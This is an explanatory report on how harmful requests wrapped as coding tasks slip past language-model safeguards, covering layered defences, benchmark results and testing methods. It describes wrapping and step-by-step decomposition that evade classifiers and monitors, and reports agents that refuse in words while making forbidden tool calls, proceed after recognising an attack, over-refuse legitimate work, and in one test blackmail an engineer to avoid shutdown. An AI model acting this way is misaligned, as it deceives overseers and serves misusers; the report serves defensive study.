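# Harmful requests framed as coding tasks: why language-model safeguards miss them and what defends against them

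## Coding tools and the safeguards around them

A coding tool is any product in which a language model writes software. A safeguard is any measure intended to stop a model from giving harmful help. The companies that run these models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware or for ways to make illegal drugs, and add further checks. Most safeguards were developed for chat, where a person asks something and reads the reply. A coding tool mostly produces artifacts such as files, scripts, data tables and web pages. A request that the model would refuse in chat sometimes succeeds in a coding tool because it is framed as ordinary software work.

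Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets out what people may not do with the company's Claude models, applies the same rules to the chat app Claude.ai and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic (2025) said it added a section on attacks against computers and networks because agent tools, including its own, were advancing rapidly. So if a coding tool provides what chat would refuse, the problem is usually in how the policy is enforced rather than how it is worded.

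### Kinds of coding tool

Code completion is the oldest kind of coding tool. It works inside a programmer's editor, where it reads the open file and perhaps some neighbouring ones, and suggests the next few lines without running any code. The programmer then accepts or ignores the suggestion.

A coding agent plans, edits files and runs commands over many steps. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in general as working in a loop in which the model picks an action, carries it out, reads the result and adjusts. The survey also grades agents by how much they may do without human approval, from level 0 (recommendations only) to level 3 (the whole job, with little or no human intervention). The level depends on the authority designers give the system, so the same model can power an assistant that only makes recommendations or a fully autonomous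 agent. The survey reviewed 274 papers and found that a model's safety training does not fully carry over once the model has tools and autonomy, which is a good reason not to judge a coding agent by how its model behaves in chat.

Agents run in an editor, in a terminal or on a company's servers, and their access varies widely. OpenAI launched its agent Codex in May 2025 as a cloud service. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards), each Codex agent worked in its own container, an isolated computing environment with a copy of the user's code. It could read and edit files and run commands such as tests, but it had no internet access while the model was in control. Claude Code has broader access. *Claude Code*, a set of third-party notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, lists shell commands,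 file editing, process management and work with the code-hosting site GitHub, all on a computer with a network connection. An organisation can configure an agent to restrict such access. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows some web domains and blocks others.

Cutting off the network limits what the agent itself can do. Codex could not flood a website with traffic from inside its container, however the user phrased the task. But the user could export the finished code and run it elsewhere, so the container did not stop Codex from writing a harmful program.

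Website builders turn a plain-language description into a working site, often hosted at a public address. The user may never look at the code, and no programmer has to review it before people visit the page. A mistake by the safeguards therefore has more immediate effects here than in a code editor.

### Wrapping

Wrapping means presenting a harmful request as part of an ordinary software task or other structured task. Suppose a bakery tells its assistant never to give out the recipe for its house bread. When a customer asks for the recipe, the assistant politely refuses. Another customer asks for a small database for a cookery app, with the house bread as one of the entries. If the assistant fills in that entry, it gives away the same recipe it refused to give the first customer.

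In the bakery example, the code only carries the forbidden text, and removing the table leaves exactly what the rule covers. With malware or a phishing page, which imitates a real website to collect passwords or money, the code itself is the harmful object and may contain no forbidden paragraph. The harm lies in what the program does or what the page is for. A phishing page can consist entirely of web code that would be unremarkable on an honest site.

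A developer may have to train for these cases separately. OpenAI reported that its existing chat training, which covers topics such as guidance on making illegal drugs, already led Codex to refuse related coding tasks, such as building a website to sell those drugs. For malware, OpenAI wrote a more detailed policy and generated new training data, then measured refusal rates of 97% on a large synthetic test and 98% on a smaller set compiled by its policy experts. The card has no comparable coding test for the other categories. It therefore supports the claim that chat training carries over to coding with only an example, and wrapping harmful requests in coding tasks gives reason to doubt that claim.

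A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent, so a harmful request that succeeds because it is framed as a coding task is a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks work for one request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works across many different harmful requests.

Wrapping differs from prompt injection, though both can involve instructions inside files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in the material an agent processes during a task, such as concealed text in an email instructing the agent to send out private messages. A third party plants that instruction and the user is the victim, whereas in wrapping the user wants the harmful result. The two therefore need different defenses. OpenAI trained Codex to ignore planted instructions by ranking trusted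 sources, including the user, above any text in a file, which does nothing when the harmful instruction comes from the user.

A vendor's strong result on prompt injection is not evidence that its model refuses harmful requests wrapped as coding tasks. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that attackers with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of a successful prompt injection against Claude Opus 5.5. The same model, working in Claude Code, refused only 81.0% of harmful coding requests. Both figures exclude the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products.

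Accidentally insecure code is a different problem, because the model has made a mistake nobody asked for, such as leaving a security hole in a login form. To help users catch these errors, OpenAI had Codex show them every change and a log of the agent's actions. That kind of review doesn't protect against harmful requests wrapped in coding tasks, because the reviewer is the person who asked for the harm.

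### The layers of protection

A well-protected coding tool applies several safeguards to a request, some before the model writes anything and some long after. Products differ in which safeguards they include. The table lists them in the order they apply.

| Layer | Information it works from | What lies outside its view |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | The user's message, sometimes with attached files | Whatever the model goes on to write |
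| Model training and system prompt | Everything in the model's working context: the request, the files it has opened, the results of commands | Who the user really is; usually also earlier sessions |
| Output classifier | The text or code that the model produces | The user's purpose, unless the output gives it away |
| Session monitor | The whole series of requests and actions | What the user does with the result elsewhere |
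| Account enforcement | The record of past flags, and account or identity details | Misuse that no earlier layer noticed |

In 2025, Codex had two monitors that checked the user's prompt or task, each a language model with written instructions. One looked for attempts to generate malware, and the other flagged tasks that broke OpenAI's policies, such as building a drug-selling website. Checking at this point catches problems early and takes fairly little compute. However, the monitor has to judge the task as the user states it, and in a wrapped request the stated task is the part that looks legitimate.

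Training gives the model a general disposition to refuse harmful requests, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the product's maker places ahead of the user's request, can refine it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat site improved how the model handled harmful requests, both in single messages and over longer conversations. This result comes from chat, but it matters to a company that builds a coding tool on someone else's model, because that company writes its own system prompt and may leave out such instructions.

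An output classifier is a separate model that checks what the main model writes and can block it. One that judges the output together with the input that led to it is called an exchange classifier. A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to produce its next word. Developers train classifiers on examples of allowed and disallowed content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

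Current products combine these methods. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.1 start with a probe that screens all traffic and forwards anything that looks related to cyber attacks or security to a trained classifier. The classifier then uses the probe's output to help decide whether to block the conversation. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, OpenAI has a similar system for its GPT-5.6 models, in which classifiers on the model's activations can pause an answer partway through while a separate check decides whether it may continue.

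When a safeguard blocks a request, the tool may send it to another model instead of refusing it. On most interfaces, a flagged request to Fable 5.1 goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Codex did much the same in spring 2026, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page warned developers that work that only resembled an attack might go to the less capable GPT-5.2. This matters when testing a coding tool, because the answer may come from a different model than the one under test.

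Classifiers also cover only the topics their makers chose. Anthropic describes the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 as excluding fraud and scams that have no malware or other cyber context, and adds that separate classifiers block some of the out-of-scope topics. The company's usage policy still forbids fraud, so a fake shop could break the policy but fall outside the cyber classifiers' scope.

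A session monitor judges a series of requests and actions as a whole. This layer matters more for coding agents than for chat, because a large job breaks down into many small steps, and few of the steps in a harmful project may look harmful alone. Anthropic weighted the training data for its cyber classifiers toward long-running agent tasks because these make widespread abuse possible. It also monitors offline, after the fact, when it no longer has to decide within seconds.

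Account enforcement is the slowest layer and takes the longest history into account. Anthropic may warn a user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access, and it notes in its policy that a block alone does not show that anyone broke the rules. According to the developer's guide *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), repeated flags in Codex could send all of an account's requests to the weaker model until the user resolved the issue or the restriction expired.

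If a company builds a coding product on OpenAI's programming interface without identifying its users individually, one abusive customer can take the whole product offline. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* page, if suspicious activity passes a set threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke the entire organisation's access to the affected models, unless the organisation sends a distinct identifier for each user. With identifiers, OpenAI can act against one person, after human review and warnings. The page also states that the interface's safeguards differ from those in Codex, so a company that buys access to the model should not assume that it also gets Codex's protections.

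An intent check is any step that assesses what the user wants the result for. It can draw on the request, the context or proof of identity, so it can take place at almost any layer in the sequence.

### Malicious, dual-use and benign requests

To decide what each layer should stop, developers generally sort requests into malicious, dual-use and benign. Anthropic's usage policy gives clear examples of malicious requests, such as creating or distributing malware and ransomware, building tools for denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a site with traffic), and making phishing websites that mimic legitimate ones. Most programming work is benign, including debugging and fixing known weaknesses.

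A dual-use request can serve either legitimate work, such as security testing, or misuse. The policy bans searching for vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's permission, but permits this on systems that the user owns or is authorised to test. The code may be identical in both cases. The difference, in Anthropic's words, is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?", and neither fact appears in the code. Text embedded in code is often easier to classify. For example, the policy's section on weapons has no matching exception for authorised work, and it forbids a chemical weapon recipe in a data file just as it does in a chat reply.

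Anthropic divided the middle group in two for Fable 5's classifiers. High-risk dual use, which the classifiers block by default, includes penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools could find anyway. The company expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin. Some categories are hard to tell apart. Debugging malware counts as prohibited and reverse-engineering it to learn how it works counts as benign, but a short request about a suspicious file could plausibly be either.

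The limits also differ between models. Fable 5 was meant to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks such searches in compiled programs, where attackers without the source are more likely to look. Some users get looser safeguards through verified access, which requires the provider to check their identity and purpose. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* still prohibits some things at every tier, including extortion and any request with stated malicious intent.

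When requests are sorted this way, a safeguard can fail in two ways. It can allow harmful output, which is measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that end in such output. It can also over-refuse, which means refusing or blocking a request that the tool should have served. Anthropic's Claude Code test groups dual-use and benign requests together because the tool should help with both. In that test, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful requests and assisted with 98.9% of the permitted ones, so its attack success rate was at most about 16% and it failed to help with roughly 1% of the legitimate requests. Those figures come from a fixed list of 122 requests, each run ten times. They do not measure the attack success rate in an adaptive test, in which the attacker changes approach after seeing the defence respond, as a determined misuser of a coding tool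 will.

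## Why safeguards that work in chat can miss the same request in a coding task

Five causes could explain why a model refuses a request in chat but fulfils it in a coding tool. First, developers used mostly conversations to train the model to refuse. Second, the filter checks the chat, but the harmful content is in a file. Third, no single step of the job reveals its whole purpose. Fourth, the model is working to complete a task, and refusing looks like failure. Fifth, the same code can serve a defender or an attacker, so the text alone isn't enough to decide whether to help. Researchers have measured some of these effects, while others are plausible guesses. The safeguard best placed to detect the problem differs by cause.

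### Chat models compared with the agents built on them

The best-known comparison involves browser agents, which operate a web browser for the user. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) paired 100 harmful browser tasks with chat requests of the same meaning. For example, where the chat version asked for a deceptive email, the browser version asked the agent to write and send it. In the main comparison, which used no jailbreak techniques, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent.

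The gap varied widely by model. As agents, GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22% and Llama 3.1 10%. All of these models date from 2024, so the figures don't describe current models. They also count attempts, whether or not the agent succeeded. GPT-4o itself judged which attempts were harmful and made some errors in both directions. The browser tasks included extra details, such as a recipient's address, so the two versions differed in more than the setting.

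*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee et al., 2025) reports a similar gap in the same 2024 model, GPT-4o. The researchers gave it ten harmful requests, three times each. As a chatbot, it refused all 30. As a web agent, it failed to refuse 46.7% of the time and completed the harmful task 33.3% of the time. With only 30 runs, each one shifts the result by more than three percentage points, so the study is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size.

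Newer models still behave differently in words and in actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mock tools for handling sensitive material such as patient records. They then checked each model's tool calls, the structured instructions a model uses to operate other software. Most of the requests used a jailbreak technique. With a neutral system prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with only 21% to 33% for the other five models. Claude did better mostly because it used tools less, making no tool call in 74% of runs. When the models did call a tool, all six stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time.

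Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared chat and tool use more directly in *Behavior Beyond Text*, testing five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured the share of harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call once the model had tools, which ranged from 10% to 52%. Because this measure covers only requests the model refused, a low refusal rate in chat does not by itself raise or lower the result. Qwen3-14B and the much larger Llama 3.1 both refused about three quarters of the requests in chat, but with tools Qwen made unsafe calls for 52% of the requests it had refused and Llama for 23%. A high refusal rate in chat therefore did not reliably predict safe behaviour with tools.

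None of these comparisons includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The nearest figure for a current model is Claude Opus 5.5's 81.0% refusal rate in Claude Code, which covers only the coding tool and not chat. The agents in these four studies also browsed websites or handled records, so the studies are indirect evidence about tools that write software.

### Refusal training that came mostly from conversation

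A model learns to program from a vast amount of text and code. Developers then use a much smaller and narrower set of examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests. According to the theory of mismatched generalisation, the model's abilities extend to formats and subjects that its safety training did not cover, so it can carry out harmful requests there that it has not learned to refuse. If the theory is right, a model that gets better at coding also gets riskier unless its safety training expands at the same pace.

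In *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, a jailbreak removed most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals but left its skill intact. The jailbroken model scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse, about the same as the 82% it scored on harmless ones.

Kumar and colleagues suspected that developers had given their models too little safety training in agent settings. They did not test this, but they did test two simpler explanations. Adding about 25,000 tokens of web page text (a token is a word or part of one) before the chat requests made only Gemini 1.5 more likely to comply with harmful requests. Giving the chatbots a set of dummy tools made little difference. Too little safety training therefore remains a reasonable guess.

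Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) that nearly all the harmlessness exercises it used to train Claude 4 were chats without tools. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of these exercises and left the users' requests unchanged. The model then improved faster on tests of its behaviour as an agent, even though it never needed the tools in the exercises. Those tests measured misconduct by the model itself, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown, so they provide little direct evidence about how it responds to users who ask for harm.

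They also found that training on a small set of chats in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas improved its conduct as an agent as much as training on a set of agent-like scenarios 28 times larger. This complicates the theory, because it shows that the benefits of chat examples can carry over to agent work. Variety and good reasoning in the examples may matter more than whether they include tools.

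Gupta and colleagues looked for the problem in the models' internal activations. For each of five models, they took the difference between the average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, which gives a direction associated with refusal. They used how far a new request's activations point in that direction as a refusal signal. The signal weakened in four of the five models when tools were available. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe tool call fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

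In most models, restoring the weak signal to its chat level prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls, which suggests that the weak signal did not cause most of them.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe call with tools | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 20% |
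| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 90% |

When a call was prevented, the model had usually stopped calling any tool and rarely made a safe call instead. The requests with tools were also worded differently from the chat versions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording.

An output classifier could catch these failures because it does not depend on the main model refusing. But it may have the same gap unless its developers train it on code. A probe tuned only on chat might also miss harmful requests, since the internal signal it reads can weaken when the model has tools.

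Measurements show that safeguards transfer poorly from chat to tools. The explanation that safety training lacked the right examples is well supported for Anthropic's older models, at least for the models' own misconduct, but it is still a conjecture for harmful requests in coding tools.

### Harm in a file while the filter reads the chat

In chat, a filter that checks only the reply covers everything the model writes. In a coding tool, the same filter can miss harmful content because the model may put it in a file or a command and reply with only a polite sentence or two.

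Cartagena and Teixeira counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final message. Across the six models, this happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check its authority before calling any tool. GPT-5.2 had the worst result. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of its 266 refusals (79.3%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's. In some runs, GPT-5.2 redacted personal data in its reply but included the real data in the tool call.

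The researchers scored only the last message, so in some of these runs the model may have fetched the data before refusing. A filter that checks only the reply would let such a run through. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024, when some agents apologised, declined and then carried on with the task. They suggested that refusal training might reward the wording of a refusal without making the model stop, but did not test this.

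Coding agents have this problem too. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) judged agents by the commands they ran and the effects in an isolated test environment. When the tests presented unsafe operations as part of normal work, agents carried out 73.61% of those in the code set, and their verbal refusal rates made them look safer than they were. Some of the remaining operations failed only because the agent lacked the skill to complete them, so a more capable model could succeed.

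Commercial filters may do better or worse than the models these studies tested. Whether a product's filter opens the files depends on how its maker built it. Shahriar and colleagues found that most of the defences in their survey act before the model computes anything, and only a minority monitor its output. Real products could therefore plausibly have the same blind spot, but none of these studies measured it there.

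An output classifier or exchange classifier can close this gap if it receives the files, commands and tool calls along with the reply. Fixed rules outside the model also help. When Cartagena and Teixeira blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results, leaks into the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral system prompt, although the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before.

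### A purpose spread over many steps

Kumar and colleagues use login attempts to show how harmless steps can add up to harm. One attempt is normal, but a long series of guesses at someone else's password is an attack. A check that looks at each attempt separately would miss it.

Chiang and colleagues added the parts of a web agent to GPT-4o one at a time to study the effect of step-by-step work. Putting the user's goal in the system prompt cut the rate of clear refusals from 100% to 93.3%. Having the model choose its actions one by one cut the rate to 73.3%, compared with 83.3% when it planned all the actions at once. Adding a running record of past actions and web pages lowered the rate to 53.3%.

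The researchers suggest that a model working step by step can fail to recognise the overall purpose. The results fit this explanation, but the difference between working step by step and planning ahead is only three runs out of 30. The running record also makes the input longer, which could itself weaken refusal, although Kumar and colleagues' test with a long web page suggests that length alone has little effect in most models.

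Agent software can also obscure the purpose of a request before the work begins. The web agent in this study rephrased the user's goal, and clear refusals rose by 13.3 points when the researchers turned the rephrasing off.

On real websites, clear refusals fell to 10%, but the agent completed only 3.3% of the harmful tasks there, compared with 33.3% on mock-up sites, apparently because GPT-4o struggled with complicated pages. Agents have become far more capable since 2024, so complicated pages now offer less protection.

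The Alan Turing Institute's *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) provides the most direct evidence from coding tools. It found that models mostly refused harmful requests placed in a file or a single code edit, but that refusals broke down across a whole workflow. The file format alone therefore probably does not explain why the model fails to refuse, although a filter that never opens the file would still miss a harmful request inside it.

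The session monitor is best placed to detect the overall purpose of a task. Rules that check each tool call separately cannot do this, as Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge of their own rules. Researchers have measured a drop in refusals over multi-step work. They attribute it to the model losing track of the purpose, but that is an interpretation. Longer tasks also involve more material to read and more pressure to finish, which could also explain the drop.

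### The pull towards finishing the task

Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a harmful request makes these objectives conflict. In a coding tool, the model may favor following instructions, because training for coding work tends to reward finished tasks and the system prompt may tell the model to complete the task.

*AgentHarm* (2024) offers suggestive evidence, since most models it tested refused less often when forced to call a tool. Part of that drop may occur simply because a model that has to call a tool has little room to decline.

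Cartagena and Teixeira applied gentler pressure to newer models by adding a few sentences to the system prompt. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with neutral instructions, 16% when the added sentences encouraged tool use, and 73% when they urged caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied less, from 74% with encouragement to 95% with caution.

Encouragement lowered the safe share in five of the six models, though the drops for Claude and Kimi K2.5 were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek V3.2's safe share rose, mainly because it called fewer tools. Gupta and colleagues found a weaker pattern, with encouragement leading to more unsafe calls in two of their five models. Across both studies, encouragement made seven of eleven models less safe, and cautious instructions made all eleven safer.

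Some models recognised the danger and still carried out the request. In 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs, Claude identified the attack in its written reasoning before going ahead, though this count is rough because it comes from a keyword search. In one case, it reasoned that the system's access controls would settle whether the user had permission. A failure to recognise harm cannot explain these runs, but a tendency to prioritise completing the task might.

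Kutasov and colleagues offer some evidence against this cause. They considered whether training for useful skills had led to Claude 4's misconduct, and concluded that gaps in its safety training were mostly responsible. One reason was that good behaviour persisted, and even improved, during further reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But that training used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it does not show what long training on coding tasks would do. The idea that a model treats refusing as failing remains a conjecture, although the effect of instructions on unsafe calls is well measured.

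This pressure does not affect an output classifier, which has no coding task to finish. Cautious instructions in the system prompt can also reduce the pressure, but even with them, Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls for 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

### Code that serves defenders and attackers alike

The text of a dual-use request does not show whether the user is authorised. Suppose 100 people ask, in the same words, for a program to scan a network for weak points, and 90 are authorised testers while 10 are attackers. However well it is trained, a check based only on the text has to treat them alike, so it either allows all the requests, including those from the 10 attackers, or blocks the 90 testers too.

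Logic alone shows that dual use is a cause, but how often it matters in practice is harder to say. The browser-agent study does not show how often, because Kumar and colleagues left out vulnerability searches meant to improve security and kept those with a hostile aim. For the same reason, dual use does not explain the rise from 12% to 74%.

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) describes refusal as useful but "context-poor". Shahriar and colleagues found that many agents for authorised security testing have abilities that an attacker could also use. Those abilities come largely from the software around the model, which supplies memory, tools and a way to plan. The underlying model often refuses the same task when asked directly. A legitimate tester may therefore need an agent that carries out tasks the model would refuse in chat.

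*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that a model can learn to recognise harm in chat because the harm is in the model's output. With agents, it argues, the harm depends on whether an action exceeds the authority the user granted, which the text does not show. It proposes least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires and enforcing that limit outside the model.

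That is a good argument for restricting what agents can do, but it fits wrapped requests less well, because the user wants the harmful result and willingly grants the agent authority. Least privilege, like the container around Codex, limits the agent but not what the user does with the finished code. Training still has a role, because some requests are plainly harmful from their text, and Codex refused nearly all of OpenAI's malware test requests after training for them.

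For the ambiguous cases, an intent check can supply the missing fact if it uses evidence from outside the request, such as proof that the user owns the system or has permission to test it. A stated purpose adds little, because an attacker can claim the same purpose as a legitimate tester.

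## Testing whether a coding tool refuses harmful work

Refusals in chat are a poor guide to how a model behaves with tools, so whoever is responsible for a coding tool has to test the tool itself. The tester collects harmful tasks that the tool should refuse and legitimate tasks that it should complete, then runs each task several times in the tool as users get it. The tester judges the files and commands that the tool produces as well as its reply, and reports both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate. Neither of two detailed published tests, JAWS-Bench and Anthropic's Claude Code test, follows all of these steps, which affects how far their scores apply to a real product.

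### Choosing harmful and legitimate tasks

A test with only harmful tasks cannot distinguish a careful tool from one that refuses everything. JAWS-Bench, the benchmark presented in *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025), has 462 harmful coding tasks and no legitimate ones, so it measures attack success but not over-refusal.

Anthropic's Claude Code test measures both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses permitted ones. Of its 122 prompts, 61 are malicious, such as requests for software that monitors people without their consent. The other 61 ask for sensitive but permitted work, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities or analysing the output of a penetration test. These prompts test over-refusal better than everyday programming tasks, which almost any model would complete. But they also produce a higher over-refusal rate than most programmers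 would experience, because few programmers spend their day on security testing.

All 122 prompts concern cyber security, so the test provides no evidence about forbidden text inside a data file, like the bakery's recipe, or about a fraudulent shop with no malware. A company that runs a website builder would learn little from it about the misuse it is most likely to face. A better test would start from the full list of prohibited uses in the provider's policy and include several tasks for each. Some tasks should ask for a program that is harmful in itself, and others for an artifact that merely contains harmful text. Each group also needs legitimate counterparts, such as a licensed pharmacy's website to pair with a site that sells illegal drugs.

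The wording of the test requests should also vary. JAWS-Bench includes some requests that state the harm openly and some that only imply it. A tool that recognises only the explicit requests may be reacting to particular words.

The tester also has to confirm that the harmful tasks are harmful. For the largest projects in JAWS-Bench, Saha and colleagues used automated code analysis and a malware-scanning service, then checked every project by hand and removed two of the 182. Legitimate tasks need the same care, especially dual-use ones, where reasonable reviewers may disagree about whether the tool should help. It makes sense to have two people label these tasks separately and to report the disputed ones apart from the rest. Otherwise, a tool could lose points for a decision the company's own staff would have made.

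### Running the tasks in the real tool

A model's behavior can change with its system prompt, its tools and the files in its workspace. Saha and colleagues tested seven models in an empty workspace, in one with a single file and in one with a project of several files. The average attack success rate was 58% in the empty workspace, about 71% with one file and about 75% with several. With one file, the stronger models agreed to nearly every request.

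Each setting used different tasks, which may explain part of the increase. The models, which include GPT-4.1, are also old, so the rates do not describe current products. Still, the results are a good reason to include existing code in a test. Most professional programming starts from existing code, and a test that always begins with an empty folder may miss the conditions in which the tool is weakest.

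The researchers also tested the same models on their own and inside a coding agent, and found that the agent raised the attack success rate 1.6-fold on average. At that ratio, a model that produced harmful output for 30% of requests on its own would do so for 48% as an agent. In the logs, agents sometimes refused at first and then went ahead during later planning or tool use, which may explain the increase. A tester should therefore let each run finish, because stopping at the first refusal would count some harmful runs as safe.

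Most of these experiments used OpenHands, an open-source agent framework (the software that gives the model tools and manages the steps). Two other frameworks, SWE-Agent and one based on OpenAI's Codex, gave similar results in the empty workspace, so the problem is not specific to OpenHands. A company still needs to test its own framework, because details such as the system prompt can change the results.

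The length of the session also matters. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, from the Alan Turing Institute, found that four models answered only 8 of 816 harmful requests in chat (204 per model) but all 816 in a longer development session. Testing only in chat would have given an attack success rate of about 1%.

Anthropic tests the model with Claude Code's usual tools and system prompt, but without the additional safeguards outside the model that may apply in the product. This is a reasonable way to measure the model's training, but it probably underestimates how well the whole product resists misuse. It may also underestimate over-refusal, since a classifier can block legitimate work that the model would have done.

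In prompt injection tests, a model alone can score very differently from a product that adds safeguards to it. In Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 browser scenarios when the model had no extra safeguards, and in none when it had the company's strongest safeguards. Quoting only the model's score or only the product's would therefore give a very incomplete picture. Those safeguards look for planted instructions, so they may do little about a user who wants the harmful result.

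The name of the model may also determine which safeguards apply. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A refusal rate measured on one therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other. A company can get a clearer result by running the same tasks with the safeguards on and off, and by recording which model answered each request in case a safeguard passed it to an older one.

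Harmful code can do real damage if it runs during a test, so testers should keep agents in isolated containers with restricted network access, as Saha and colleagues did. A company that builds on another firm's model should also agree on the test with that firm in advance, because a long series of harmful requests looks like abuse and could lead the firm to restrict the company's account.

### Judging the artifacts as well as the reply

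A judge who reads only the chat reply can miss the harm, as Cartagena and Teixeira's results for GPT-5.2 showed. Counting refusals can also overstate harm, because an attack would count as successful even if the agent agreed and then wrote only a harmless teaching example.

Saha and colleagues dealt with both problems by judging each run in four stages. The table gives the results for the empty workspace, averaged over the seven models.

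| Stage | What the judge decides | Share of requests that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | The agent did not refuse | 61% |
| Harmful | The artifacts could cause harm | 58% |
| Parses | The code has no syntax errors | 52% |
| Runs | The program starts and finishes without an error | 27% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the first two stages. It received the request, the names and contents of the files, a summary of the agent's work and written criteria. Only artifacts that it labelled harmful reached the later stages. Standard programming tools then checked the syntax, and a separate agent tried to run the program. This agent could read files and run commands but not edit anything, so it could not repair a broken program and then report that the program worked.

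Several of the researchers checked the judging model by labelling a random sample of 100 artifacts themselves. They disagreed with it on three, and in each case one side had chosen "unclear" and the other "harmful". They also checked 50 of the running agent's decisions and found no mistakes, though a sample that small can't rule out a true error rate of up to about 6%. An outside check would be stronger evidence, because the researchers were judging their own system.

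The share of programs that run is less than half the share that are harmful, so the headline figure depends heavily on which one is reported. For a company protecting its tool, the harmful share is the better measure, because a program that crashes may need only a small correction, which the user can ask the same tool to make. Newer models are also much better at coding than these, so the gap between the two shares is probably smaller now.

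Some artifacts, such as a weapon recipe in a data table, are fully harmful as soon as the model writes them, without being run. The later stages of JAWS-Bench suit programs, but a tester needs other criteria for text and web pages, such as whether the information is correct and specific enough to use.

It also helps to know whether a tool refused a task or was unable to do it. Anthropic separates the two in its tests of online influence campaigns by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has reduced harmlessness training. In the Anthropic card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, this version of Mythos 5.1 earned median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two simulated campaigns. The fully trained model refused both, so it was declining work that it had the skill to do, at least in simulation. Most companies outside the major developers lack access to a helpful-only version, but they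 can use legitimate tasks of similar difficulty instead. A tool that completes those probably has the skill for the harmful ones.

Some responses are hard to classify, even for a careful judge. In a test on elections, a user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model kept declining, but it described how someone could create such a list. Anthropic acknowledged that this description could make the task easier. A yes-or-no judgment would count that conversation as a refusal, so a separate category for partial help is useful.

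Questions from the model cause a similar problem. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 is more likely than Sonnet 4.6 to raise concerns early, for example by asking what an artifact is for before starting work. If the test doesn't include a reply, the run ends with neither a refusal nor an artifact. The tester could prepare a standard reply for each task and judge what the model does next.

Changes to the grading method can also affect scores. In a test of political even-handedness, the results for Anthropic's earlier models changed slightly after the company improved its grading of responses that appear partly in artifacts. The effect could be much larger in a coding test, where most of the output is in artifacts.

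### Counting both kinds of error

Anthropic ran each prompt ten times in its test, for a total of 610 malicious and 610 legitimate runs per model. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious runs and succeeded on 91.55% of the legitimate ones. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, refused only 76.60% but succeeded on 97.33%.

Sonnet 4.6 failed to refuse malicious requests in about 143 runs, compared with about 47 for Sonnet 5. Failures on legitimate work rose from 16 runs to just over 51. A run counts as harmful if the model did not refuse the request, whether or not the resulting program would have worked.

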